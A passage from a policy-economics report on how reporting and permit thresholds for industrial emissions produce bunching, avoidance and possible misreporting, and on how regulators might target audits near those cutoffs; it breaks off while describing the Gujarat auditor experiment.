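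She then estimated how much those plants went on releasing. Agencies and researchers who add up the reports implicitly assume that they released nothing more. At the other extreme, a plant might keep releasing the amount in its last report indefinitely. As a middle case, Bennear assumed that unreported releases shrank as fast as reported ones, by about 5 per cent a year for all releases and 20 per cent for on-site releases.

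| Releases and period | Fall in reported releases | Fall if unreported releases shrink like the rest | Fall if unreported releases stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, 1990–1999 | 36.7% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| All releases, 1991–1999 | 53.9% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| All releases, 1991–1998 | 23.7% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| On-site releases only, 1990–1999 | 75.7% | 68.2% | 43.1% |

The published version, *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), concludes that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline may come from plants that fell below the cutoff. That matches the second and fourth rows, where the worst case removes 23 of 54 percentage points and 33 of 76. In the other two rows, missing reports could explain much more of the decline, and in the first they could explain nearly all of it. Bennear gave more weight to the series that starts in 1991, because reported off-site releases had risen between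 1990 and 1991. The third row, calculated from her yearly figures, leaves out 1999, when reported releases fell by 40 per cent. Plants that had just dropped out accounted for little of that fall, so including 1999 makes the missing reports look less important. The on-site figure is steadier, and 40 per cent is a reasonable ceiling for it.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic. It carries forward a plant's last reported release, even if that was 15,000 pounds, but a plant that uses less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical can hardly release more than that. The assumption did fairly well, though, in the 287 cases where a plant dropped below the cutoff and later started to report again. On average, these plants then released 796 pounds more than in their last report before the gap. They may not be typical, because they had gone back above the cutoff.

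Unreported releases can also distort rankings of plants. When Bennear sorted plants into four equal groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45 per cent of the placements could be wrong for this reason.

None of this shows that the plants misreported their use or dropped below the cutoff on purpose. The law let them stop reporting if they used as little as they said, and nobody in the study checked how much they used. Plants whose use was close to 10,000 pounds were more likely to drop below it, as we would expect if they were managing their use to avoid the report. But ordinary changes in production would also take the nearest plants across the line most often.

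The greenhouse-gas programme is much less exposed to false clean-ups, because a plant that lawfully stops reporting removes fewer than 25,000 tonnes a year from the record. If 1,000 plants had left since 2011 and each still emitted almost that much, about 25 million tonnes a year would be missing. According to Barrett and colleagues, reported direct emissions fell from about 3,320 million tonnes in 2011 to 2,580 million in 2023, so this would explain only about 3 per cent of the fall.

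### Power plants above and below the line

Federal energy statistics cover small power plants as well as large ones, so researchers can compare plants on both sides of the greenhouse-gas reporting cutoff. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021), a working paper without peer review, uses these data for 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. It compares the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity at plants inside and outside the reporting programme, before and after the programme began in 2010. Emission rates at the covered plants fell by 7 per cent relative to the others. With different statistical controls, the estimate ranged from about 4 to 10 per cent.

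To check that the fall was not just a change in reporting, the researchers also calculated emissions from the fuel each plant burned, and found a fall of about 4 per cent. Much of the difference between this and the fall in reported emissions comes from the choice of controls. When each plant is compared only with itself, reported emissions fall by 5.0 per cent and fuel-based emissions by 4.2 per cent. The two data sets also cover different years. The plants supply the fuel figures too, so the check is not fully independent. Still, a plant that wanted to lie about its emissions would have to falsify its fuel records as well, and there is little sign here that many did.

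Covered plants that burned coal or oil were also more likely to switch their main fuel, which would cut emissions without misreporting. Whether the reporting programme caused the change is less clear, because natural gas became cheap in the same years, which favoured plants that could switch. Yang and colleagues ask why cheap gas would make a coal plant just above the cutoff more likely to switch than one just below it. But their comparison includes plants of every size. A quarter of the yearly records come from plants that generated more than 1.2 million megawatt-hours. At a typical emission rate, that is about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 40 times the cutoff. Plants that large may respond to fuel prices differently from small ones.

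Companies with at least one covered plant, however, did not lower the average emission rate across all their plants. At their plants outside the programme, the rate rose by 25 to 56 per cent relative to the plants of companies with nothing in the programme. The lower of these two estimates is only weakly significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that owners moved emissions from plants that had to report to plants that did not.

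If so, all the reports are accurate and the response is real, with covered plants becoming cleaner and the others dirtier. Someone who had only the programme's own reports would see the improvement but miss the offsetting rise, because most plants below the cutoff do not file. For this reason, Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, advises governments to make reporting duties as broad as possible.

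The shift probably cannot explain the whole result, however. The average plant in the sample emitted roughly 1.2 million tonnes a year, so a 7 per cent cut comes to about 85,000 tonnes. A plant outside the programme has to stay under 25,000 tonnes in total, and the average company in the study owned only one or two such plants, so they could not have absorbed most of the emissions that the covered plants cut. Thin company-level data are a simpler explanation for part of the result. About 93 per cent of the 744 yearly company records belong to companies with a covered plant, which leaves only about 50 records for comparison.

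### New plants in California

California requires emissions reports from many sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes, so a histogram of reported emissions includes sites on both sides of that cutoff. Only sites above it have to join the state's cap-and-trade system, which requires a permit for each tonne emitted. This creates a much stronger incentive to stay below the cutoff than the federal programme does. CSIS's *Beyond Climate Policy*, an article from a Washington research institute, puts the cost of federal reporting at about 300 million dollars a year, or roughly 35,000 dollars per site. The average price of a Californian permit rose from 10 to 22 dollars, so a plant that had to buy all 25,000 permits would pay between 250,000 and 550,000 dollars a year.

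Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, compared emissions reports for 2011, before the cap-and-trade system began, with those for 2013. In 2013, many more firms reported emissions just below 25,000 tonnes, and the number of firms dropped sharply at that cutoff. A density test found no significant jump at the cutoff in the years before the system began, but found a significant one in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021.

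The cluster disappeared when Oumarou included only firms that had reported in 2011. Among these firms, the test was significant only in 2017 and 2021. He concludes that new firms chose equipment that would keep them under the cutoff, while existing firms found it too expensive to replace theirs. That is plausible, because a company still designing a plant can decide how large to make it.

This comparison counts a firm as new if it has no report for 2011, whether it had just opened or had only just started to report. The share of firms below the cutoff rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2012, and a change in who had to file would produce such a jump more easily than a wave of new plants sized to stay below the cutoff. The dates when the new firms began operating would help to settle the question.

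The Californian evidence cannot show whether any of the reports were false. Oumarou compares reported emissions in one year with reported emissions in another, and his initial simple model assumes that firms choose how much to emit and cannot lie about it. The lack of a clear cluster among existing firms is weak evidence against widespread lying. Replacing an old plant's equipment is expensive, but an old plant can report a lower number as easily as a new one, so if false reports were common, we would expect a cluster among old plants too. California also shares its cutoff with the federal programme, so some plants may have wanted to avoid both.

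### After a controversy

The clearest sign of misreported emissions comes from a setting with no reporting cutoff. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 896 listed companies and 480 climate controversies between 2012 and 2021. They estimated each company's emissions from its production and counted the gap between that estimate and the reported figure as underreporting. Underreporting rose in the four years after a controversy over air pollution, but not after comparable controversies about social or other environmental issues.

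A company that reports lower emissions than the model predicts may really have become cleaner. Gipper and colleagues checked for this and found the largest gaps among companies that had not sold polluting assets, invested in cleaner technology or developed green patents. These companies also had more complex subsidiaries and relied more on estimated than on measured emissions. Real cuts seem unlikely to be concentrated in such companies. Some could have cut emissions cheaply in ways the model might not capture, such as running their equipment better, but the overall pattern fits misreporting better.

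After a controversy, the companies also became more likely to hire outside firms to vouch for their figures. This reduced the underreporting only if the board also oversaw the matter.

Under the GHG Protocol, the standard that most companies follow, a company that buys or sells a business should revise its past emissions so that the years are comparable. If a company that emits 100 units buys a plant that emits 20 and does not revise its past figures, its emissions will appear to rise by 20 per cent. If it later sells the plant without revising them, its emissions will appear to fall by 17 per cent. Gipper and colleagues found that the same company was more likely to revise its past figures in years when it made acquisitions, and less likely to do so in years when it sold something. If the missing revisions were due only to disorganisation, the company would presumably forget them in both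 cases.

The study uses company-wide figures that investors read, taken from a commercial database, rather than the certified reports that plants submit to EPA. It is good evidence that companies will skew emissions figures when they have a reason to and room for judgement, but it provides little evidence of how often plants do so to stay below 25,000 tonnes.

### What happened to the federal proposal

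In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the greenhouse-gas reporting requirement for nearly every kind of source. It would keep the requirement for parts of the oil and gas industry but suspend it until 2034. According to CSIS, EPA argued that the reports serve no purpose required by statute and so do not justify their cost. By late October 2026 the agency had received more than 50,000 comments but had not adopted the proposal, and its administrator had reportedly not settled even the preliminary scope of a final rule, according to National Law Review. Some of the comments came from businesses that wanted to keep at least part of the programme because they used it to meet foreign legal requirements and to show that their products were low in carbon, according to The National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

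The existing rules therefore still apply, although EPA has twice postponed the reports for 2025. On 22 October 2026, two environmental groups sued over the second delay. Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the delayed 2025 reports.

CSIS suggests that EPA could instead make reporting voluntary and raise the cutoff in stages. A higher cutoff would spare small sites the cost of reporting but leave more plants out of the record, including some to which owners could move production. By contrast, Washington State is lowering its cutoff for electric power companies from 10,000 tonnes to zero, so they must report any emissions from 2027.

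## Permit limits on potential emissions under the US Clean Air Act

The permit system under the US Clean Air Act sorts plants by their potential to emit, whereas the greenhouse-gas cutoff applies to what a plant emitted in a past year. Potential to emit is the most a plant could release in a year under its design and the enforceable limits in its permit, such as pollution controls it must run or a cap on its operating hours.

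A plant is a "major source" if its potential emissions reach a threshold, by default 100 US tons (about 91 tonnes) a year. The threshold is 25 tons in some areas that miss federal air-quality standards by a wide margin, and 10 tons in the South Coast district around Los Angeles. Major sources face stricter emission standards, more frequent permit renewals and more enforcement. In areas that miss the air-quality standards, they must also buy offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Part of this burden is fixed and part rises with each ton, so the threshold creates both a notch and a kink.

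### One boiler, several ways under 100 tons

Suppose a plant has a single boiler that emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full load (an invented figure). With no limit in the permit, the calculation assumes that the boiler runs flat out for all 8,760 hours of the year:

30 × 8,760 = 262,800 pounds, or 131.4 tons

The plant is therefore a major source, even if it only uses the boiler in winter. If the operator accepts a permit that caps the boiler at 6,500 hours a year, the result is:

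30 × 6,500 = 195,000 pounds, or 97.5 tons

The plant is now a "synthetic minor" source. *EPA Oversight of Synthetic Minor Source Permitting*, an article from the law firm Mitchell Williams, describes this as a plant whose potential emissions would reach the threshold without the restrictions it accepts in its permit. A plant whose ordinary design keeps it under the threshold needs no such restrictions.

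Other boilers with the same design could reach the same part of the histogram in different ways.

| What the operator does | Potential to emit (tons) | Actual emissions before (tons) | Actual emissions after (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps a boiler that ran 8,000 hours at 6,500 | 97.5 | 120 | 97.5 |
| Caps a boiler that ran 1,750 hours at 6,500 | 97.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Fits a burner that emits 20 pounds an hour and still runs 8,000 hours | 87.6 | 120 | 80 |
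| Accepts the 6,500-hour cap, runs 8,000 hours and falsifies the log | 97.5 | 120 | 120 |
| Accepts no cap, but states the hourly rate as 22 pounds instead of 30 | 96.4 | 120 | 120 |

The first and third operators made real cuts, and the last two misreported. The second is harder to classify, but its case is closest to avoidance. The legal definition counts enforceable limits, so the cap does lower potential emissions and the figure of 97.5 tons is accurate, but the boiler burns as much fuel as before. The operator has still given up the option to run it for more hours. If the boiler would otherwise have run for 8,000 hours in one year out of twenty, the cap prevents 22.5 tons of emissions in that year, or about 1.1 tons a year on average.

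The less likely an operator is to need the hours that a cap rules out, the less it gives up by accepting the cap. So we should expect many of the plants just under the threshold to resemble the second boiler, although some will have made real cuts to get there.

Potential emissions can also fall well after the activity has stopped. In 2019 ExxonMobil amended the permit for a chemical plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to remove rubber production equipment that it had already shut down. A researcher who saw only the permits would date the reduction to the amendment rather than the shutdown.

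A tight spike in reported potential emissions just under a 100-ton threshold is less suspicious than a similar spike in reports of last year's emissions, because the operator and the regulator agree on a permit limit in advance, and an honest operator can ask for 99 tons.

### The evidence from 46,348 plants

Ozaltun and colleagues collected potential-to-emit figures from permits in nine American states for what they describe as the first plant-level analysis of this quantity. Their preliminary slides of September 2025 cover 46,348 facilities and 426,968 facility-years (one facility in one year). They use the pollutant with the highest potential relative to its threshold, most often volatile organic compounds, the fumes from solvents and fuels. About 82 per cent of the records fall under the 100-ton threshold. Nearly half come from Illinois, but this breakdown is only approximate because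 the state shares on the slide add up to 109 per cent.

The researchers report substantial bunching below the thresholds. They plot plants facing the 10-, 25- and 100-ton thresholds separately, which helps distinguish the effect of the thresholds from a preference for round numbers. If permit writers simply liked the figure 100, plants facing the 25-ton threshold would also bunch there, even though 100 tons is not their threshold.

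Major sources also receive more enforcement, scoring about half a standard deviation higher on an index that combines inspections, certifications, formal and informal actions, penalties and violations. This does not show that major sources behave worse, because the index mixes routine paperwork with real scrutiny and closer inspection finds more violations. The additional enforcement is still one reason to remain a minor source, much as Spanish firms stayed under a revenue threshold to avoid closer monitoring.

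The study then fits a model in which plants differ in productivity and choose how much of their output to give up to reduce pollution. Minor sources pay an implicit price for each ton they emit. Major sources pay a higher price and a fixed cost. Some plants respond by stopping at the threshold, which leaves a gap above it. The estimates are:

| Quantity in the model | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
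| Smallest unconstrained major source | 123.6 tons | No plant chooses a potential between 100 and 123.6 tons |
| T | 0.867 | Major sources of a given size are 13 per cent rarer than the curve for minor sources predicts |
| γ | −0.517 | How quickly plants become rarer as size increases |
| Noise | 0.076 | Recorded potential typically differs from the chosen figure by about 8 per cent |

The figure of 123.6 tons understates how far the effect reaches, because the plant at that point has already cut back in response to the higher price per ton. The model's formulas also give the potential it would have chosen under the rules for minor sources:

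123.6 × 0.867^(1/−0.517) ≈ 163 tons

Plants that would have chosen between 100 and about 163 tons therefore stop at 100. The number of plants that do this is about 1.8 times the number that the curve would put between 80 and 100 tons.

Some plants do appear between 100 and 123.6 tons, and they are treated as noise in the model. Some of their operators may instead not have known a cap was available, or may have thought applying for one was not worth the trouble. Kleven and Waseem's correction for inertia would treat such plants differently, so the estimated gap depends partly on whether that correction is used.

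The slides also give preliminary prices for each ton of pollution: 364 dollars for nitrogen oxides, 1,822 for volatile organic compounds and 2,961 for particulate matter. All three use the same average payroll, 38 workers at 52,915 dollars each, and differ only because average emissions differ, at 65, 13 and 8 tons respectively. The differences are therefore weak evidence of how strictly the rules treat one pollutant compared with another. The Census Bureau's data centre had not yet released the estimates of what other policies would do.

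### Comparing potential with actual emissions

The model assumes that actual emissions are a fixed share of potential emissions, so a plant that lowers its potential emissions by a quarter also emits a quarter less. The second boiler violates this assumption. If many plants are in the same position, the model will overstate the cost of being a major source, because it estimates that cost from the output that plants seem to give up to avoid major-source status.

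Ozaltun and colleagues applied the test described earlier for any second measurement. They grouped plants by how far their potential emissions were from the threshold and averaged the actual emissions recorded in state inventories. They also plotted actual emissions as a share of potential emissions. The scale of that graph runs only from 0.18 to 0.22, so plants near the threshold emit about a fifth of their potential.

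A jump in this share just below the threshold would suggest that plants had lowered their potential emissions without cutting actual emissions in proportion. At 1,750 hours, the invented boiler emits 26.3 tons, which is 20 per cent of its original potential of 131.4 tons and 27 per cent of its capped potential of 97.5 tons. Suppose 80 such plants join 100 ordinary ones just below the threshold, and the ordinary plants emit 20 per cent of their potential. The average share there rises to about 23 per cent. It would stay at 20 per cent if the 80 plants had cut their actual emissions in proportion to their potential.

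A jump would therefore show that potential had fallen further than emissions. It would not show whether anyone had lied, because a boiler whose operator understated its hourly rate would also emit about 27 per cent of its stated potential. According to the slides, potential to emit is "hard, not impossible" to manipulate, since consultants and regulators calculate it for each unit. An engineer would have to check the hourly rate to tell a false figure from a lawful cap that changes nothing.

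A smooth line would not prove that the reports are honest either, because plants usually supply the data in state inventories. An operator who falsifies the hours log can use the same hours in both calculations, so a plant that secretly breaks its cap would look like one that keeps to it.

If the graph averages each plant's actual emissions as a share of its potential emissions, and that average is at most 22 per cent, no more than about a quarter of plants can be emitting 90 per cent or more of their potential. Most limits near the threshold therefore leave plants plenty of room to emit more. This weakens the researchers' claim that many large firms "shrink" to avoid regulation, at least if shrinking means producing less. But it does not rule out real cuts, since a better burner lowers potential and actual emissions in the same proportion and leaves the share unchanged.

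Following individual plants would help more. The data contain about nine yearly records per facility, so a researcher could compare the change in a plant's emissions after it accepts a limit with the change at similar plants that did not accept one. Even then, a plant may accept a limit because it has already lost orders, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the fall in emissions to the limit.

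### Whether the limits hold

An emissions cap restricts a plant only if someone can enforce it. An inspector has little to check partway through the year if the permit only limits emissions to less than 100 tons a year. Limiting the boiler to 6,500 hours a year, with an hour meter and a monthly log, lets the inspector see whether the plant is on course to exceed the limit.

In *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021), the EPA Office of Inspector General warned that without clear and enforceable limits, plants with synthetic-minor permits may emit as much as major sources while avoiding the stricter rules. Among other steps, it recommended that the EPA update its guidance on what makes a limit enforceable in practice and make sure that states let the public take part in decisions on these permits.

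The plants most likely to matter are "SM-80" sources, which Mitchell Williams (2021) defines as synthetic minors that emit, or could emit, at least 80 per cent of the major-source threshold. The boiler at 97.5 tons is one. In a later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that since at least 2006, EPA had not ensured that regulators in Texas and California's South Coast district identified these plants. The Inspector General blamed weak reviews by EPA's enforcement office and unenforceable guidance. The audit does not give the number of plants that broke their limits, and regulators who have not identified the SM-80 plants are unlikely to know it either.

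In July 2026 EPA proposed revising the rules on public involvement in minor-source permits, including those for synthetic minors, according to *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*, an article by the environmental consultancy ALL4.

### When a plant can stop being a major source

Hazardous air pollutants such as benzene have their own thresholds. A plant is a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. A major source must meet standards based on the best-controlled plants in its industry. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* explains that these standards often push emissions well below the thresholds, which raises the question of whether such a plant should still count as major.

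Suppose a plant would emit 30 tons of one pollutant without controls, and the required controls cut this to 3. If the plant can now accept a limit just under 10 tons and become an "area source", the legal term for a smaller emitter, it may be able to run its controls less often and emit 9.9 tons. Its potential emissions have fallen from 30 tons to 9.9, so a histogram of permits would make this look like a reduction. Every report is true, but the plant's actual emissions have more than tripled. Such plants reach the threshold from below, as some of the Venetian students and Pakistani companies did.

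EPA has changed its policy several times on whether a plant can leave the strict standards by limiting its emissions. Under its 1995 "once in, always in" guidance, a plant subject to those standards on the first compliance date stayed subject to them permanently. EPA withdrew the guidance in 2018, and a 2020 rule let plants reclassify at any time once they had limited their emissions. EPA estimated that the rule would increase emissions by 919 to 1,258 tons a year.

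A 2024 rule restored part of the old policy by requiring plants covered by strict standards for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things to keep meeting those standards even after they reclassified. Congress passed a resolution overturning the rule, which President Trump signed on 20 June 2025. EPA now treats the 2024 rule as though it had never taken effect. On 2 January 2026 it removed the rule's text and restored the 2020 version, which it expects to save $65.5 million a year (Federal Register, 2026).

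The restored rule requires a plant that reclassifies to notify EPA, giving the date and the standards that applied before and will apply after. EPA must publish these notices, so a researcher could use them to follow each plant's emissions from before the change and see whether emissions rose towards the new limit.

Environmental groups and a coalition of states have been challenging the 2020 rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., since January 2021. In November 2025 the court set a timetable for the environmental groups' lawsuit, with their opening brief due on 23 January 2026 (Inside EPA, *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case*, 2025). The court moved the dispute over EPA's new definition of potential to emit into a separate case and put that case on hold. The definition determines which limits a plant may count when it calculates its potential to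 emit.

The main case was still undecided in February 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filed a related lawsuit in August 2025. It argues that the loss of the 2024 rule gives it new grounds to challenge EPA's 2015 decision that existing standards met the agency's legal duties on the seven persistent pollutants. The court has put this case on hold until it decides on the 2020 rule.

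## Choosing which near-threshold reports to audit

EPA's SM-80 category directs inspectors to plants just below the major-source threshold. Whether inspectors should concentrate there depends on how many reports just below the threshold are false.

### What an audit near the cutoff finds

In the invented industry, 48 of the 180 plants that report between 24,000 and 24,999 tonnes actually emit 25,000 or more. If a regulator audits plants in this bin at random, about 27 per cent of the audits uncover a false report. If it instead picks 180 of all 2,000 plants at random, only about 16 of them fall in this bin, and auditing those uncovers about four of the 48 false reports.

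If 5 per cent of the reports in ordinary bins are again too low, one audit in twenty there will find an under-report, and the error will usually matter less. For example, a plant that reports 18,000 tonnes but emits 19,000 would be exempt from the duty even if it reported correctly.

The regulator can estimate that there are 80 excess reports but cannot see how many of them are false. If an audit costs 2,000 dollars, the cost of finding each false report varies greatly:

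| Share of the excess that is false | False reports among the 180 | Audits that succeed | Cost per false report found (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 44% | 4,500 |
| 60% | 48 | 27% | 7,500 |
| 30% | 24 | 13% | 15,000 |
| 10% | 8 | 4% | 45,000 |

If all 80 plants had really cut their emissions, the bin would contain only the five or so false reports that any bin has, among 180 plants instead of 100. Fewer than 3 per cent of audits would find a false report, a lower rate than in an ordinary bin. A few dozen random audits in the bin would give the regulator a rough idea of which row applies before it commits the rest of its budget.

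The success rate leaves out the effect of audits on later reports and on people who are not audited. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite a study of American states from 1977 to 1986 which found that each dollar raised by audits generated about six more. That figure is uncertain, because tax authorities may audit more where people cheat more. Kleven and colleagues note that reviewers doubt the statistical methods used to address this problem.

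Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) find in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally raise later compliance, while cheaper audits by post sometimes lower it. A regulator that sent a standard letter to all 180 plants might therefore save money but get less honest reports the following year.

### When lying pays

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later described it as a choice between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is safe because the tax on it is known. Hidden income is risky, because it escapes tax if nobody finds it and bears a penalty rate if somebody does. A taxpayer hides at least some income if

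t > pθ

where t is the tax rate, p the chance of detection and θ the rate charged on hidden income after detection, including the tax itself. If θ is twice t, evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. In the model, people hide less as p or θ rises. The effect of a higher tax rate is unclear, because it makes hiding each unit more rewarding but also leaves people poorer and so less willing to take risks.

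The same comparison works for a fixed duty. Suppose the duty costs a plant 10,000 dollars, and a plant caught lying must pay for the duty plus a fine of 10,000 dollars. Lying is then cheaper on average than complying if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent.

Real audit rates are far below one half. Dhami (2007), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, puts the expected return on evasion at 91 to 98.5 per cent, so the simple model predicts that everyone hides some income, but the evidence suggests that about 30 per cent do. Third-party reports and guilt each explain part of the gap. Guilt acts as a "conscience tax" in a later version of Sandmo's model. Sandmo adds that people may overestimate the chance of detection.

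### Auditing every report below a line

In the simplest version of the model, the chance of detection is the same whatever someone reports, although Allingham and Sandmo also let it depend on the report. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde asked whether a tax authority could do better by using the report to decide whom to audit. Under their cutoff rule, the authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more.

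Suppose the tax authority audits every report below 50,000 dollars and none at or above it. Someone who earned 80,000 can safely declare 50,000 but not 49,000. Someone who earned 30,000 has to declare it truthfully, because an audit is certain. In Reinganum and Wilde (1985), *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, this rule does at least as well as random audits. When the tax and the fine are fixed sums, it is also the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

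The rule limits false reporting but doesn't end it, and it causes false reports to cluster at 50,000 dollars. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article about this research in Caltech's magazine, also points out that the authority audits only people with no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no money.

This is why the rule depends on commitment. Once the returns have arrived, an authority that wants to save money would cancel the audits, since it knows that the low reports are honest. If taxpayers expect it to do so, someone who earned 80,000 will declare 30,000. The authority therefore has to bind itself in advance, for example through a law or a published policy, and keep paying for audits that find nothing. That promise would be hard to keep if a budget office judged auditors by the money they recover.

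Reinganum and Wilde later worked with the lawyer Michael Graetz on a model in which the authority cannot commit to an audit policy in advance and audits only when that is worthwhile. Some taxpayers always comply and others lie if they gain by it. In the invented bin, if an audit costs 2,000 dollars and the regulator values each discovery at 20,000, auditing is worthwhile only while more than 10 per cent of the reports are false. With 132 honest reports, that threshold is about 15 false ones. Above it, the regulator would audit every plant and plants would no longer gain by lying, but below it the regulator would stop auditing and lying would spread again.

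The balance also requires an audit rate of 50 per cent, at which a plant facing the 10,000-dollar duty does equally well by lying or complying. The 27 per cent success rate is therefore unlikely to last once plants notice the audits. A fall to 10 per cent would mean the audits were working, but it could easily be mistaken for a reason to stop them. According to Caltech, in the simplest version of this model, having more people willing to lie changes neither the number of lies nor the number of audits.

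### How plants react to a known window

Reinganum and Wilde's rule covers every report below the line, so a regulator that audits only reports from 24,000 to 24,999 tonnes applies only part of it. If plants know the window, all 48 liars can report 23,900 tonnes instead. The audited bin then holds 132 honest reports and no false ones, while the unaudited bin below it holds 148 reports, of which 48 (32 per cent) are false.

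If the regulator widened the window to everything from 20,000 tonnes up, it would have to audit 580 reports to find the same 48 lies, a success rate of 8 per cent. Covering every report down to 15,000 tonnes would take 1,080 audits.

Underreporting has a limit because bigger lies are easier to detect. An audit rule can reinforce that limit by making audits more likely for lower reports. Kim Border and Joel Sobel, who studied the most efficient audit schemes in theory, concluded that within a class of taxpayers the audit rate should fall as reported income rises. A narrow audit window has the opposite effect at its lower edge. If a report of 24,100 tonnes is certain to be audited and one of 23,900 is never audited, it is safer to underreport by more.

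The audit window also imposes costs on honest plants. It contains 132 of them, and about 100 would have been there without any duty. If an audit costs each plant 3,000 dollars in staff time, the window creates a second notch at 24,000 tonnes. A plant that earns 10 dollars a tonne would give up as much as 300 tonnes of output to get below it.

Some plants may move above the cutoff to avoid an audit. If complying with the duty costs only 2,000 dollars, a plant at 24,900 tonnes saves 1,000 dollars by emitting another 100 tonnes, or claiming to, and avoiding the audit. This is unlikely where the duty is expensive, but more plausible where the duty is only a yearly form and the audit means several days of inspectors on site.

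Border and Sobel's scheme would compensate taxpayers with a rebate if an audit showed they had reported truthfully. Border did not expect it to become law, partly because honest taxpayers who were not audited would get nothing.

### Ways to choose that are harder to game

A regulator can make lower reports less attractive by reducing the audit rate gradually as the reported figure falls, instead of ending audits at a cutoff. Suppose getting caught costs a plant 20,000 dollars, including the duty, and hiding another 1,000 tonnes costs it 1,000 dollars in extra trouble and risk. Cutting the audit rate by 5 percentage points then lowers a cheating plant's expected penalty by 1,000 dollars. If the rate falls by no more than 5 points for each 1,000 tonnes, the plant gains nothing by reporting an even lower figure.

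If the regulator audits 50 per cent of reports just below the cutoff and lowers the rate to 5 per cent at 15,000 tonnes, it needs about 315 audits, compared with 540 if it audits half of all reports below the cutoff. Every plant still faces some risk of an audit, and the regulator can publish the rule. But the regulator has to know roughly how much it costs plants to hide emissions. If hiding them is cheaper than it thinks, the audit rate will fall too steeply, and plants that file false reports will report even lower emissions to reduce their chance of an audit.

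Keeping the window secret avoids the need for this calculation. In the 1980s, the American tax authority used a secret formula to score returns by how much an audit would probably change them. It built the formula from about 50,000 random, line-by-line audits every two or three years, which also meant that returns that looked normal still faced some risk of audit. But secrecy makes it harder for the regulator to prove that it is keeping a promise to audit. Firms may also learn the window over time. Kleven and colleagues observe that professional tax preparers cut a client's tax more or less aggressively depending on how much audit risk the client will accept. A consultant who files reports for 50 plants could work out the window from which of them are audited.

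A mismatch with other data is harder for a plant to avoid, because it does not depend on where the reported number falls. Take the noisy second reading from the earlier example, which is one bin too high or too low for half of all plants. Suppose that the regulator audits only those of the 180 plants whose second reading is 25,000 tonnes or more:

| Method | Audits | False reports found | Audits that succeed |
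|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of the bin | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| Audits where the second reading is above the cutoff | 75 | 42 | 56% |

The second method also leads to audits of 33 honest plants whose readings happened to be too high, compared with 55 under random selection. A plant gains nothing by lowering its false figure to 23,900, because its second reading stays the same. It can still try to influence the other data, for example by buying part of its fuel from a supplier that does not report.

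According to Caltech, the American tax authority comes closest to a commitment when it matches returns against employers' forms, because everyone knows that understating wages leads to an audit. Wilde concluded that the government would do better to remove opportunities to cheat than to fine-tune audits.

### Choosing by past violations

A regulator can also base inspections on a plant's past record, which the plant cannot change by altering this year's report. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied such a system in Texas, where the state environmental agency enforces federal water pollution and hazardous waste laws.

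The agency scores each plant on its violations over the past five years, with older ones counting less. It scores each owner with a weighted average over all the owner's plants. Both scores affect how often inspectors visit and how large the penalties are. The data cover 7,379 plants and 5,345 owners from 2012 to 2020.

Plants with the same owner tended to have similar numbers of violations per inspection, with a correlation of about 0.5. The average plant with a clean record had a 28 per cent chance of an inspection in a given year, compared with 44 per cent for one with the worst scores. When a plant's scores rose, inspectors later found fewer violations there. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the scores caused the improvement, because inspections, scores and behaviour all affect one another.

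They therefore built a model and simulated enough extra inspections to raise each plant's chance of inspection by an average of 10 percentage points. For owners of several plants, they measured the social cost of pollution implied by the agency's own choices. Compared with inspections that ignored the scores, aiming the extra inspections at plants with bad scores lowered this cost by 55 per cent, and aiming them by the owner's score lowered it by 76 per cent.

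Deterrence accounted for 67.5 of the 76 points gained by using the owner's score, and better information about where to look accounted for 8.7. An owner who knows that a violation at one plant will bring inspectors to all the others has more reason to be careful at every plant. Deterrence again requires inspectors to commit to visiting the other plants even when they expect to find little.

These results apply only partly to reports near a threshold. Most violations in Texas were procedural lapses, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly, that inspectors could see on site. A plant that has understated its emissions for ten years without an audit has a clean record. The owner's score helps only if the owner has several plants, and nearly 60 per cent of plants in Texas belonged to an owner with just one. Past violations would be useful alongside random audits, but a regulator needs the random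 audits first to find out who has misreported.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Many regulators leave the checking to private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether this works in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably took few or no measurements.

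The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in several ways:

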